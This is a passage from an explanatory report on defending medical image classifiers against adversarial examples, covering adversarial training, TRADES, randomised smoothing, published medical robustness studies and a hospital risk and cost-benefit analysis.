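2. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
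3. It moves any pixel that has gone over the budget back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, recalculating the gradient each time.
5. It adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, using their original, correct labels.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π( *x*ᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)) ),

where *x*ᵗ is the image after *t* rounds, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, and Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120, the budget is 4 grey levels and α is 2. The random start might put it at 121. If brightening it raises the loss, the next round takes it to 123 and the one after that to 125, which the projection cuts to 124.

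Each update changes the model, so adversarial examples made for an earlier version may no longer cause errors. The attack therefore runs inside the training loop, generating new altered images for each update.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of clean images and images altered by one-step attacks, which cut its error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when attacks are allowed to make large changes to an image, a network trained on one-step attacks can learn to recognise the narrow set of images they produce and remain defenceless against an attack that repeats the step.

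The researchers also checked whether the repeated search misses much stronger attacks. For several images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the budget, and the final losses were all similar. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. An attacker may also find a method unlike this search.

The experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, used a budget of 8 grey levels and seven rounds with a step size of 2. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven rounds and 45.8% under twenty. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack may lower it. A supplier that tested only the one-step attack could have reported an accuracy ten points higher than the twenty-round result for the same model.

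### TRADES and the price of stability

Training only on altered images gives a developer no direct control over how much accuracy on ordinary images to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the model's robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly, but so narrowly that a change within the budget can make it misclassify them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, clean error was 12.7% and robust error under the strongest attack was 54.2%, so boundary error was the difference, 41.5%.

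Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over θ of E₍*x*,*y*₎ [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + (1/λ) × max over *x′* of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)) ].

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the original image, *f*(*x′*) is its output for a version altered within the budget, and 1/λ is a weight the developer chooses. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the answers on the clean and altered images, whether or not they are correct.

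Suppose the classifier gives a patient with a collapsed lung a probability of 90% on the original X-ray and 60% on the altered one. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is about 0.23. With a weight of 1, the second term makes up about two-thirds of the total loss. With a weight of 6, it makes up 93%, so training concentrates on keeping the answer steady.

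Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 and tested each network with a twenty-round attack and a budget of about 8 grey levels:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it further to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. A supplier has to choose a weight, and a hospital could reasonably ask which one it chose and why.

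The stability term needs no labels, so a developer could also train on X-rays that no radiologist has read. This is attractive in medicine, where images are usually easier to get than expert labels.

### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, within a stated limit on how much the input is changed, whereas adversarial training can't. Exact methods of checking a network for adversarial examples had worked only on networks of moderate size when *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee that applies to any classifier, however large.

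The method starts with an ordinary classifier *f*, preferably trained on noisy images. To read an X-ray, the software makes many copies, adds different random noise to each and asks *f* to classify them all. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the most common answer:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest probability P(*f*(*x* + *z*) = *c*).

The noise *z* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ at every pixel.

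Suppose that *f* answers "collapsed lung" on at least 90% of the noisy copies, and an attacker changes the image by δ. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the change moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nothing else is known about *f*, so the proof must cover the worst possible arrangement of its answers.

In that arrangement a flat boundary cuts through the cloud at right angles to the attacker's move, and all of the "healthy" answers lie on the side towards which the cloud is moving. For 90% of a normal distribution to lie on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. That number is Φ⁻¹(0.9), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a distance from its centre. As the cloud moves, the share of "collapsed lung" answers falls to no less than

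Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where *p* is the lower bound on the original share, here 0.9, and Φ does the reverse conversion. The vote holds as long as this share stays above one half, which it does until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The certified radius is therefore

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. After a change half that long, the model would still classify at least 74% of the copies as "collapsed lung". For more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues use *R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)), where *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability of the leading class and *p*_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up.

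The radius limits the total change to the image, but the attacker chooses how to divide that change among the pixels. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over 50,176 pixels alters each by 0.32/224, or about 0.36 of a grey level. If the attacker spreads it over only 100 pixels, each can change by about 8 grey levels. If the attacker alters a single pixel, it can change by about 82.

This certificate would not cover the attack on the linear classifier, which changes every pixel by one grey level, a change with a length of 224/255, or 0.88. With the same noise, at least 99.98% of the copies would have to agree for the radius to reach 0.88. If σ were 0.5, 96% agreement would be enough, but the classifier would have to recognise a collapsed lung through twice as much noise.

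### What the certificate covers

The guarantee holds against every method of attack, including attacks by someone who knows the model's parameters. A hospital would use it to reason from the X-ray it received back to the original. If the software certifies the received X-ray with a radius of 0.32, and an intruder changed the X-ray by less than 0.32 on the way, the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer for the original.

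The answer may still be wrong, since the certificate only guarantees that no change within a small radius altered it. Substituting a different patient's image, adding a visible patch or rotating the film normally exceeds that radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the model produces its output, so an intruder can still overwrite the worklist.

The certificate is also slightly uncertain, because the software can't try every possible noise pattern. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to identify the leading class and another 100,000 to estimate its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. If the lower bound on the share is one half or less, the software abstains. An attacker can force it to abstain by splitting the vote, so the hospital needs a rule for such cases. Sending them straight to a radiologist would be safer than leaving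 them at the bottom of the list.

Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, a hospital with 300 X-rays a day would have needed more than nine hours to certify them. Without certification, the software could classify an image from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds, but it gave no answer for 12% of images at the lowest noise level.

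More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### Scanner noise and opponents

Developers of medical models routinely use data augmentation, which varies the training images by rotating them, changing the contrast or adding noise. This prepares a classifier for images from another hospital's scanner or of a patient who moved. The variations are random and don't target the model's weaknesses. An attacker picks the change that most increases the model's error, and randomly varied training images will almost never contain it.

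Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with random changes of the same size as the attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, hardly better than the 89.4% without such training. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. Random changes helped so little because they mostly cancel out, as in the linear example.

Randomised smoothing is consistent with this, even though its classifier also trains on noisy images. Its guarantee comes from the vote when the classifier is in use, and the noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A supplier that trains with noise but classifies each X-ray only once gets no certificate.

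Adversarial training does not replace augmentation either. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* that it does not guarantee good results on natural variations such as a change in contrast. It may help with some variations. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that it helped with artificial blur, noise and similar corruptions on four of five medical datasets. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combine the two methods by training the classifier on adversarial examples and penalising it when its answers on the clean, augmented and adversarial versions of an image differ. A supplier's statement that it trained a model on "varied and noisy data" is therefore evidence of preparation for ordinary differences between hospitals, but little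 evidence of protection against attacks.

### Computation, data and clean accuracy

Every round of the attack needs another pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-round attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation, so a model that normally trains in a day would take more than a week. Researchers have developed less demanding versions, but a supplier that uses one should test the result with a full repeated attack, because one-step training can fail badly.

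The model may also have to be larger. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, small networks that could learn the task from clean images sometimes assigned every image to the same class when trained against the repeated attack.

Robust training also needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic ones, over forty times the number of chest X-rays the NHS takes in a year. The model reached 74% robust accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. They predicted that even with unlimited computation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90%. Developers of an X-ray classifier could also generate synthetic images, but these would have to show disease correctly, and the study found that poorer synthetic images helped less.

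The loss of clean accuracy affects every patient, including those whose images nobody has tampered with. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% after adversarial training can reach 95.2% with ordinary training, which means it classifies 79 more images per thousand correctly. Mouton and colleagues measured losses of 2 to 12 percentage points on medical images.

Mouton and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps explain the loss. They altered medical images by up to 4 grey levels per pixel so that a classifier gave each one a randomly chosen label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those labels. To a specialist, the new training set would look mislabelled. Yet the new classifier scored 59% on unaltered tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% on unaltered chest X-rays (guessing would give 50%).

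Only a faint pattern that people can't see linked the images to their labels, so such patterns must carry real diagnostic information. Attackers can also change them easily. Robust training teaches a model to rely on them less, which makes the model less vulnerable but also loses diagnostic information. Some loss may therefore be unavoidable, although better data and larger models can probably reduce it.

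### Choosing a budget for medical images

Much research on photographs uses a budget of 8/255, but that figure is a convention, which is a weak reason to use it for X-rays. It is doubtful even for photographs, because changes of that size can make an image stop matching its original label, and training a model to keep that label then teaches it something false. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model and estimated that around 10% of all attacked images no longer matched their original label.

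This could happen more easily in medicine, where a slight difference in brightness may be the sign of a disease. The effect of the budget also depends on how the software converts a scan into grey levels. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) used a test object whose inserts differed from their surroundings by 45 or 55 units.

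The same budget ε can remove a finding in one product and be harmless in another, depending on the range of units the software maps to 255 grey levels. If the range is 1,500 units, a budget of 4 grey levels is about 23.5 units. An attacker could darken an insert and brighten its surroundings by that much, a total change of 47 units, which would completely erase the fainter inserts. If the range is 400 units, even a budget of 8 grey levels allows a total change of about 25 units, and both kinds of insert remain.

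Some researchers have adjusted the budget for this reason. *SORA* (2026), which presents a faster form of adversarial training, uses 3/255 instead of 8/255 for greyscale tissue images, to keep the changes invisible and the labels correct. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues chose a different budget for each dataset. For X-rays and ultrasound, they looked for the point where an ordinary model's accuracy began to fall. The experiment is informative, but it ties the budget to one model's weakness instead of to what an attacker can change or a radiologist would notice.

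A small budget can still be a serious test, because an undefended model may fail well below 8/255. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that when the attacker knew the model, attacks on one family of medical imaging models succeeded about 93% to 94% of the time at every budget from 2/255 to 32/255. But an intruder who can rewrite an image file can exceed the developer's budget, and a model trained for 3 grey levels may fail at 10. The developer needs radiologists to establish which changes would hide a finding and which they would notice, and the supplier should state the budget in the original units of the scan as well as in grey levels.

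## Whether robust training lowers the risk of attack on medical AI

In laboratory tests, robust training makes medical image classifiers much harder to fool with small changes to an image. It is less certain to make a hospital safer, because attackers don't have to keep their changes small and because the training can make a model miss disease in unaltered images. The laboratory results may also overstate the protection, since researchers have repeatedly announced strong defences that failed once someone attacked them properly.

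### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Finlayson and colleagues published their attacks as a preprint in 2018 and in the journal *Science* in 2019. Besides the pneumothorax classifier, they attacked one that looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and one that looked for melanoma in skin photographs. Accuracy fell to zero for both, from 91.0% for the eye disease classifier and 87.6% for the melanoma classifier. They saw no simple, general fix for the models in the short term and urged developers to consider protecting the images as well, for example with digital fingerprints.

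One reason for their caution was *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why many defences looked better than they were. Suppose the software rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest 10 before the classifier reads an X-ray. Changing a pixel by one grey level then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack has nothing to follow. But the classifier is no more stable than before, and an attacker who leaves the rounding out when calculating the gradient, then puts it back when checking the result, can still find a damaging change. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, found that seven depended on hiding the gradient, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it did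 not depend on hiding the gradient.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but many did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the developers had attempted such tests.

Medical researchers ran into similar difficulties. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022) attacked models that classify cancer from tissue slides, and reported that adversarial training could help but required precise knowledge of the type of attack in advance. They also found that vision transformers, a newer network design, were as accurate as conventional networks and far harder to fool, without any special training. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is fair only if the attacks are equally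 well suited to both designs.

Better testing tools have since become standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who recommend using adaptive attacks, trying several different kinds and checking that each has run long enough to converge. AutoAttack, a widely used package, automates part of this by running four attacks with fixed settings. One of them, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. AutoAttack is a good test of a plain classifier, but a defence with extra parts, such as the rounding step, should also be tested with an attack designed around those parts.

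### Where general benchmarks stand

RobustBench, a public ranking of robustly trained classifiers, uses AutoAttack to compare them on photographs. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, listed the most robust model for each of its main tests:

| Photographs | Budget per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
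| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

This is real progress, since the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored only 45.8% on a weaker test. But the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of the photographs when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may not reflect the latest research.

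Bunzel also calculated how much accuracy is lost with robust models, by comparing 186 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the test, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the gaps were still 4 to 14 points when only exact matches were included.

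The choice of attack can change which model appears more robust, even among well-made models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of ImageNet models under both AutoAttack and a gradient attack with 100 rounds, at a budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. One model was more accurate than another under the 100-round attack (48.4% against 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%). A hospital choosing between two such products on the 100-round results would have picked the less robust one.

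### Experiments on medical images

RobustBench does not cover medical images, so the evidence on them comes from separate studies with different tasks, attacks and measures. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial training against realistic images from a generative model. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) combined adversarial training with image cleaning. The table lists their results alongside those of studies from earlier sections. An arrow shows the change from before to after robust training.

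| Study | Task and data | Attack and budget | Clean result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, April 2026 | Tissue slides | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 88.6% → 76.1% | About 0% → 57.5% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Retinal scans | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 82.9% → 72.6% | About 0% → 59.0% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 83.7% after training | About 0% → 73.9% |
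| *SORA*, June 2026 | Tissue slides | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 84.9% after training | 35.5% after training |
| Pal and colleagues, August 2026 | Chest X-rays, 15 conditions | Generated images, no pixel budget | AUROC 0.799 before training | AUROC 0.444 → 0.536 |
| Balli and colleagues, June 2026 | CT scans of a test object | Carlini–Wagner, which seeks the smallest effective change | No significant change | Attack success 52% → 7% |
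| Gerhart and Iyangar, October 2025 | Skin lesions | Evasion attacks, budget not stated | 3% drop with the hybrid defence | Hybrid blocks 72% of attacks |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, June 2025 | Chest X-rays, mammograms, ultrasound | 20-round gradient attack, several budgets | Some loss on ultrasound only | Above 70% on ultrasound at the largest budget |

The most convincing results come from Mouton and colleagues, because they used AutoAttack on five datasets. Undefended models got almost every attacked image wrong, while adversarially trained ones reached a balanced accuracy of between 57% and 74%. Balanced accuracy averages the results for each class so that a common class cannot dominate. On some datasets, adversarial training substantially lowered accuracy on unattacked images, by more than 12 points for tissue slides.

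Those images were only 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 X-ray has 49 times as many pixels, and in the earlier linear example, an attacker's influence grew with the number of pixels. Robust accuracy could therefore be lower on images of the size hospitals use. The researchers expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not checked.

The tissue-slide result in *SORA* shows how much the budget can matter. At 8/255, twice the budget Mouton and colleagues used, the model classified only 35.5% of attacked slides correctly. The budget probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results, because they trained different networks and measured accuracy differently. Still, a supplier could truthfully describe either model as "adversarially trained".

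#### Chest X-rays from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, often guided by a written prompt. Pal and colleagues added noise to a real chest X-ray and had such a model reconstruct it, while a search adjusted the prompt until the classifier misclassified the image. The result looks like an ordinary X-ray. Because the whole image can shift slightly, a limit on how much each pixel can change does not describe the attack.

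The classifier had an AUROC of 0.799 on unaltered X-rays and 0.444 on the generated ones, which is worse than guessing. Retraining it with attack images as 50% of the samples raised the AUROC on generated X-rays to 0.494, and using 75% raised it to 0.536. The 75% version therefore recovered only about a quarter of the lost AUROC. Against a conventional repeated gradient attack, it recovered about a third, rising from 0.496 to 0.599. The paper gives no score on unaltered X-rays after retraining, so it is unknown whether retraining made the classifier less accurate for ordinary patients.

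Adversarial training may still work on X-rays despite this result. The researchers generated attack images and added them to the training set, whereas the usual method creates new ones against each updated version of the model. Balli and colleagues saw no improvement from retraining on ready-made attack images until they generated the images during training. Doing that with a diffusion model would be slow, but it might work better.

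The attack also seems to have changed the disease shown in some images. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of images in a simpler test with one condition, but for only 73.8% in the 15-condition test used to assess the defences. For the other 26.2% of images in that test, a classifier that changed its answer may have been correct about the altered image. These percentages are rough because only one clinician took part.

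#### Large gains on a CT test object

Balli and colleagues reported the best combination of results. Their model looks for faint inserts in CT scans of a plastic test object and predicts how confidently a person would see them, which helps hospitals choose a radiation dose. They used 30,000 images from one scanner. After adversarial training, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when they also trained the model to resist attacks on its estimate of the insert's position. The model's performance on unaltered scans did not change significantly.

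The 7% success rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack is probably too low. A one-step gradient attack, normally a much weaker test, still succeeded about 60% of the time against the retrained model when it could change each pixel by 0.1 on the normalised brightness scale. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no such limit, so it should have found changes at least as effective. It rarely did, which suggests that its search was getting stuck, a problem the 2019 checklist warns researchers to look for. The one-step attack had also succeeded more often against the undefended model, at up to 75% compared with 52% for Carlini–Wagner.

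The improvement for very small changes looks more reliable, since the one-step attack almost never succeeded with changes below 0.01. But the researchers did not run AutoAttack or a repeated gradient attack. The plastic object with ten cylindrical inserts is also much simpler than a patient, and it may be easier to make a model both accurate and robust when it has so little to learn.

#### A hybrid defence for skin images

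Gerhart and Iyangar found that adversarial training alone cut the success of attacks by 58% and lowered clean accuracy by 12%. Adding image compression, a filter that smooths out isolated pixels, and a step that removes noise inside the network blocked 72% of attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 3%. If the result holds, the combination gives better protection with less loss of accuracy.

The paper offers little evidence that robust training lowers the risk of attack on medical AI. The methods section describes a data poisoning attack made with the tool Nightshade, but the claims about defences concern evasion. The researchers mention two standard gradient attacks without giving an attack budget, and they don't report accuracy under attack before and after the defences were applied. They also say that the hybrid kept 89% of the original clean accuracy, which would be a drop of 11%, not 3%,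 unless they meant that accuracy itself was 89%.

An informed attacker can also take compression and smoothing into account, as with the rounding in the earlier example. Gerhart and Iyangar do not describe an attack that does so. Their study justifies testing hybrid defences properly, but not yet buying one.

#### Robust training with augmentation

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues wanted one model that was robust to both attacks and ordinary differences in contrast. On chest X-rays, their combined method was 3 to 5 points less accurate than plain adversarial training under the stronger attacks, but it handled changes in contrast much better. Neither method lost accuracy on clean X-rays. On ultrasound, plain adversarial training was more robust, and both methods lost some accuracy on clean images.

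The mammogram results are harder to explain. Even an undefended model stayed above 50% until the budget reached 5, and the researchers suspected that high-resolution images are harder to attack. A simpler explanation may be that the attacks were very small. The budget appears to cover the total change to the image, and a total change of 5 spread evenly over 1,024 by 1,024 pixels alters each pixel by only about 1.2 grey levels.

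The ultrasound accuracy figures may also be too high. The dataset has 3,119 frames from 195 videos, and the paper doesn't say whether frames from the same video could appear in both the training and test sets. If they did, the model would have been tested on near-copies of its training images.

#### What none of the studies tested

None of the five medical teams designed an attack specifically to defeat its own defence. This omission matters most for the hybrid defence and least for Mouton and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack directly against a plain adversarially trained network with no extra parts to get around.

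None of the teams tested its classifier on images from a hospital that had not supplied its dataset. Mouton and colleagues used artificial blur, noise and similar changes, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues artificially changed the contrast. Pal and colleagues left tests across institutions for future work. A classifier can lose accuracy at a new hospital for many ordinary reasons, and nobody has shown whether the robustness measured in these experiments would hold there.

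### From robust accuracy to risk

Robust accuracy describes what happens after an attacker has got an altered image to the model. A hospital wants to know how likely an attack is to harm patients, which also depends on everything before and after that point:

risk = P(attempt) × P(access) × P(success) × P(unnoticed).

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Robust training mainly affects the third. It doesn't stop anyone from attempting an attack, protect the archive or make staff check a suspicious result.

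Some invented figures show how much that matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone tries to manipulate the X-ray classifier, a 20% chance that they gain access, a 90% chance that the altered images fool the model and a 50% chance that nobody notices in time. The yearly risk is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.0045, or 0.45%.

Now suppose that robust training cuts the chance of success from 90% to 40%, but only for small changes. If 30% of attackers are confined to small changes and the others can do as they like, overall success is

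0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.75.

Robust training more than halved the attacks' success rate in the laboratory test but lowered it by only a sixth in the hospital. If every attacker can replace the whole image, the success rate stays at 90%.

| Situation | Chance of success | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No robust training | 90% | 0.45% |
| Robust training, all attackers confined to small changes | 40% | 0.20% |
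| Robust training, 30% confined to small changes | 75% | 0.375% |
| Robust training, all can replace the image | 90% | 0.45% |
| No robust training, chance of access halved | 90% | 0.225% |

Halving the chance that an attacker gains access lowers the risk more than robust training does in every case except the one where all attackers are limited to small changes. It also works against people who want to steal records or lock the archive.

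Nobody knows the chance of an attempted attack, since there are no confirmed clinical cases to count, but robust training lowers the risk by the same proportion whatever that chance is. If 30% of attackers are confined to making small changes to an image, the risk falls by a sixth, whether one hospital in twenty faces an attempt each year or one in ten thousand. The share of attackers confined in this way matters much more, and a hospital can influence it. For example, checking scanner signatures shuts out intruders in the archive, who could otherwise replace the whole image.

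Robust training may also indirectly lower the last probability, the chance that an attack goes unnoticed. An attacker who can no longer fool the model with an invisible change may try a visible one. If that lowered the chance of going unnoticed from 50% to 40%, the risk in the 30% case would fall from 0.375% to 0.30%. This only helps if a person looks at the image in time to act.

### How realistic evasion attacks are

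The argument that evasion is a serious clinical threat begins with the financial incentive for fraud. Finlayson and colleagues noted that the US spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and that one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. They described a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could try to stop such fraud by having an AI system confirm every skin image before paying. A dishonest doctor would then have a reason to alter borderline images.

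Drug companies could have an even larger motive. Trials of cancer drugs often measure tumours on scans, and Finlayson and colleagues cited a median revenue of $1.67 billion per drug within four years of approval. If regulators let an algorithm measure the tumours, a company could make a lot of money by slightly altering each scan. Insurers might also cheat, by making mild disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery.

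Other papers make similar arguments. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) predicts attacks on systems that support insurance decisions and drug approvals, and reports that imaging systems had more security problems than any other connected medical devices. *Jekyll* (2021), a study of attacks with generative image models, also cites widespread fraud and weak security in healthcare.

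The opposing view is that somebody who can alter an image usually has an easier way to get what they want. An intruder in the hospital network can overwrite a score or send another patient's X-ray. A dishonest doctor can enter a more expensive billing code. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that this practice is already common and suggested that it could itself count as an attack on payment algorithms. The evasion cases NIST recorded outside medicine also involved simple tricks, such as masks and cropped pictures.

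Finlayson and colleagues answered the suggestion that a fraudster would just swap images. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything the doctor has submitted before. This would catch a borrowed image but not a slightly altered one. The argument is good against simple swaps but weaker against the kind of attack in the 2019 CT-GAN study, in which neural networks added or removed tumours in the patient's own scan. Because the rest of the anatomy stays the same, the altered scan would probably pass an identity check. Robust training offers no protection here, because a model that finds no tumour in a scan from which one has been removed is describing the image correctly.

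The 2020 study quoted a market forecast that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. The forecast covered every industry and was not a count of actual attacks, so it doesn't settle the question for medical AI. The absence of confirmed clinical cases since then somewhat supports the sceptics, although successful fraud with borderline images would be very hard to detect.

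Specifying the attacker resolves much of the disagreement. The sceptics are probably right about an intruder in a hospital's own network, who has many easier options. The case for concern is stronger when a doctor or company submits images to an algorithm that someone else controls. The submitter can't change the score and may face an identity check, but fully controls the image before sending it. The motive depends on whether the algorithm's output decides who gets paid, so this threat will grow if insurers and regulators rely on such systems without human review.

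### When robust training is worth its cost

The main drawback of robust training is that the model misses more disease in unaltered images. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the classifier on 100,000 X-rays a year, of which 1,000 show a collapsed lung. If robust training lowers its sensitivity (the share of those cases it finds) from 90% to 88%, 20 more patients with a collapsed lung would stay in the ordinary queue each year.

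In the 30% case above, the training lowered the yearly risk of a successful attack by 0.075 percentage points. If such an attack would hide 200 collapsed lungs, the training prevents an average of

0.00075 × 200 = 0.15 missed cases a year.

Robust training would therefore cause more than a hundred times as many misses as it prevented. The figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of over 100 to reverse the conclusion. For a triage tool inside a well-protected network, robust training is not worth even a small loss of sensitivity.

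The balance is different for an insurer that checks 100,000 skin images a year, if doctors have altered 2% of them. Suppose these doctors make only small changes because an audit would expose large ones. If robust training cuts their success rate from 90% to 40%, it prevents 1,000 unjustified approvals. If it also lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 2 percentage points, the system makes 1,960 more mistakes on the other 98,000 images. The training is then worth it only if an unjustified approval does at least about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That is plausible when the approval leads to unnecessary surgery and a doctor can quickly appeal against a mistake.

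The measured losses vary too much to settle the question for any particular product. Mouton and colleagues found losses of 2 to 12 points, Balli and colleagues found no significant loss, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found a loss only on ultrasound. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the figure that matters most. With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients that the model correctly clears), so a loss of 5 points could mean that sensitivity fell by 10 points and specificity didn't change, or the reverse.

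A supplier can often recover the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold at which the classifier flags an X-ray. More healthy patients will then move to the top of the list, and urgent patients will wait behind them. To compare the two versions of the model fairly, the supplier can set each version's threshold so that both flag the same number of healthy patients, then count how many collapsed lungs each finds. The supplier should do this separately for important groups of patients, because an average could hide a large loss in one of them.

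Robust training can also help models handle poor-quality images, even when there is no attack. On tissue slides with artificial blur, noise and similar faults, Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained model scored 45.8%, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary one. On retinal scans, the scores were 60.9% and 27.7%. A hospital with old scanners might value this more than the protection against attack. But the ordinary models had not been trained on such faults, and data augmentation might achieve much of the improvement at a lower cost. On the pneumonia X-rays, adversarial training did not give the best results.

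If a supplier can show that the robust version finds as many collapsed lungs in the hospital's own X-rays as the ordinary version does, the remaining cost is mostly computing. The supplier pays for this once per model version and can spread the cost across all its customers, so even a modest reduction in risk could justify it.

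## Screening inputs before the model reads them

Robust training changes the classifier. Screening leaves it alone and checks or cleans each X-ray on the way in, so a hospital can add it to a product it already owns, for example in the routing software between the archive and the classifier. There are five main kinds of check:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Format and metadata validation | The DICOM file and the hospital's order for the examination | Accept, or reject with a reason |
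| Unusual-input detection | The image, or numbers the classifier calculates from it | A score for how far the image is from the training images |
| Adversarial-example detection | The image and the classifier's response to it | A score for how likely it is that someone altered the image |
| Purification | The image | A cleaned image for the classifier |
| Model comparison | One image, sent to several models | Agreement or disagreement |

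### Wrong files and unusual images

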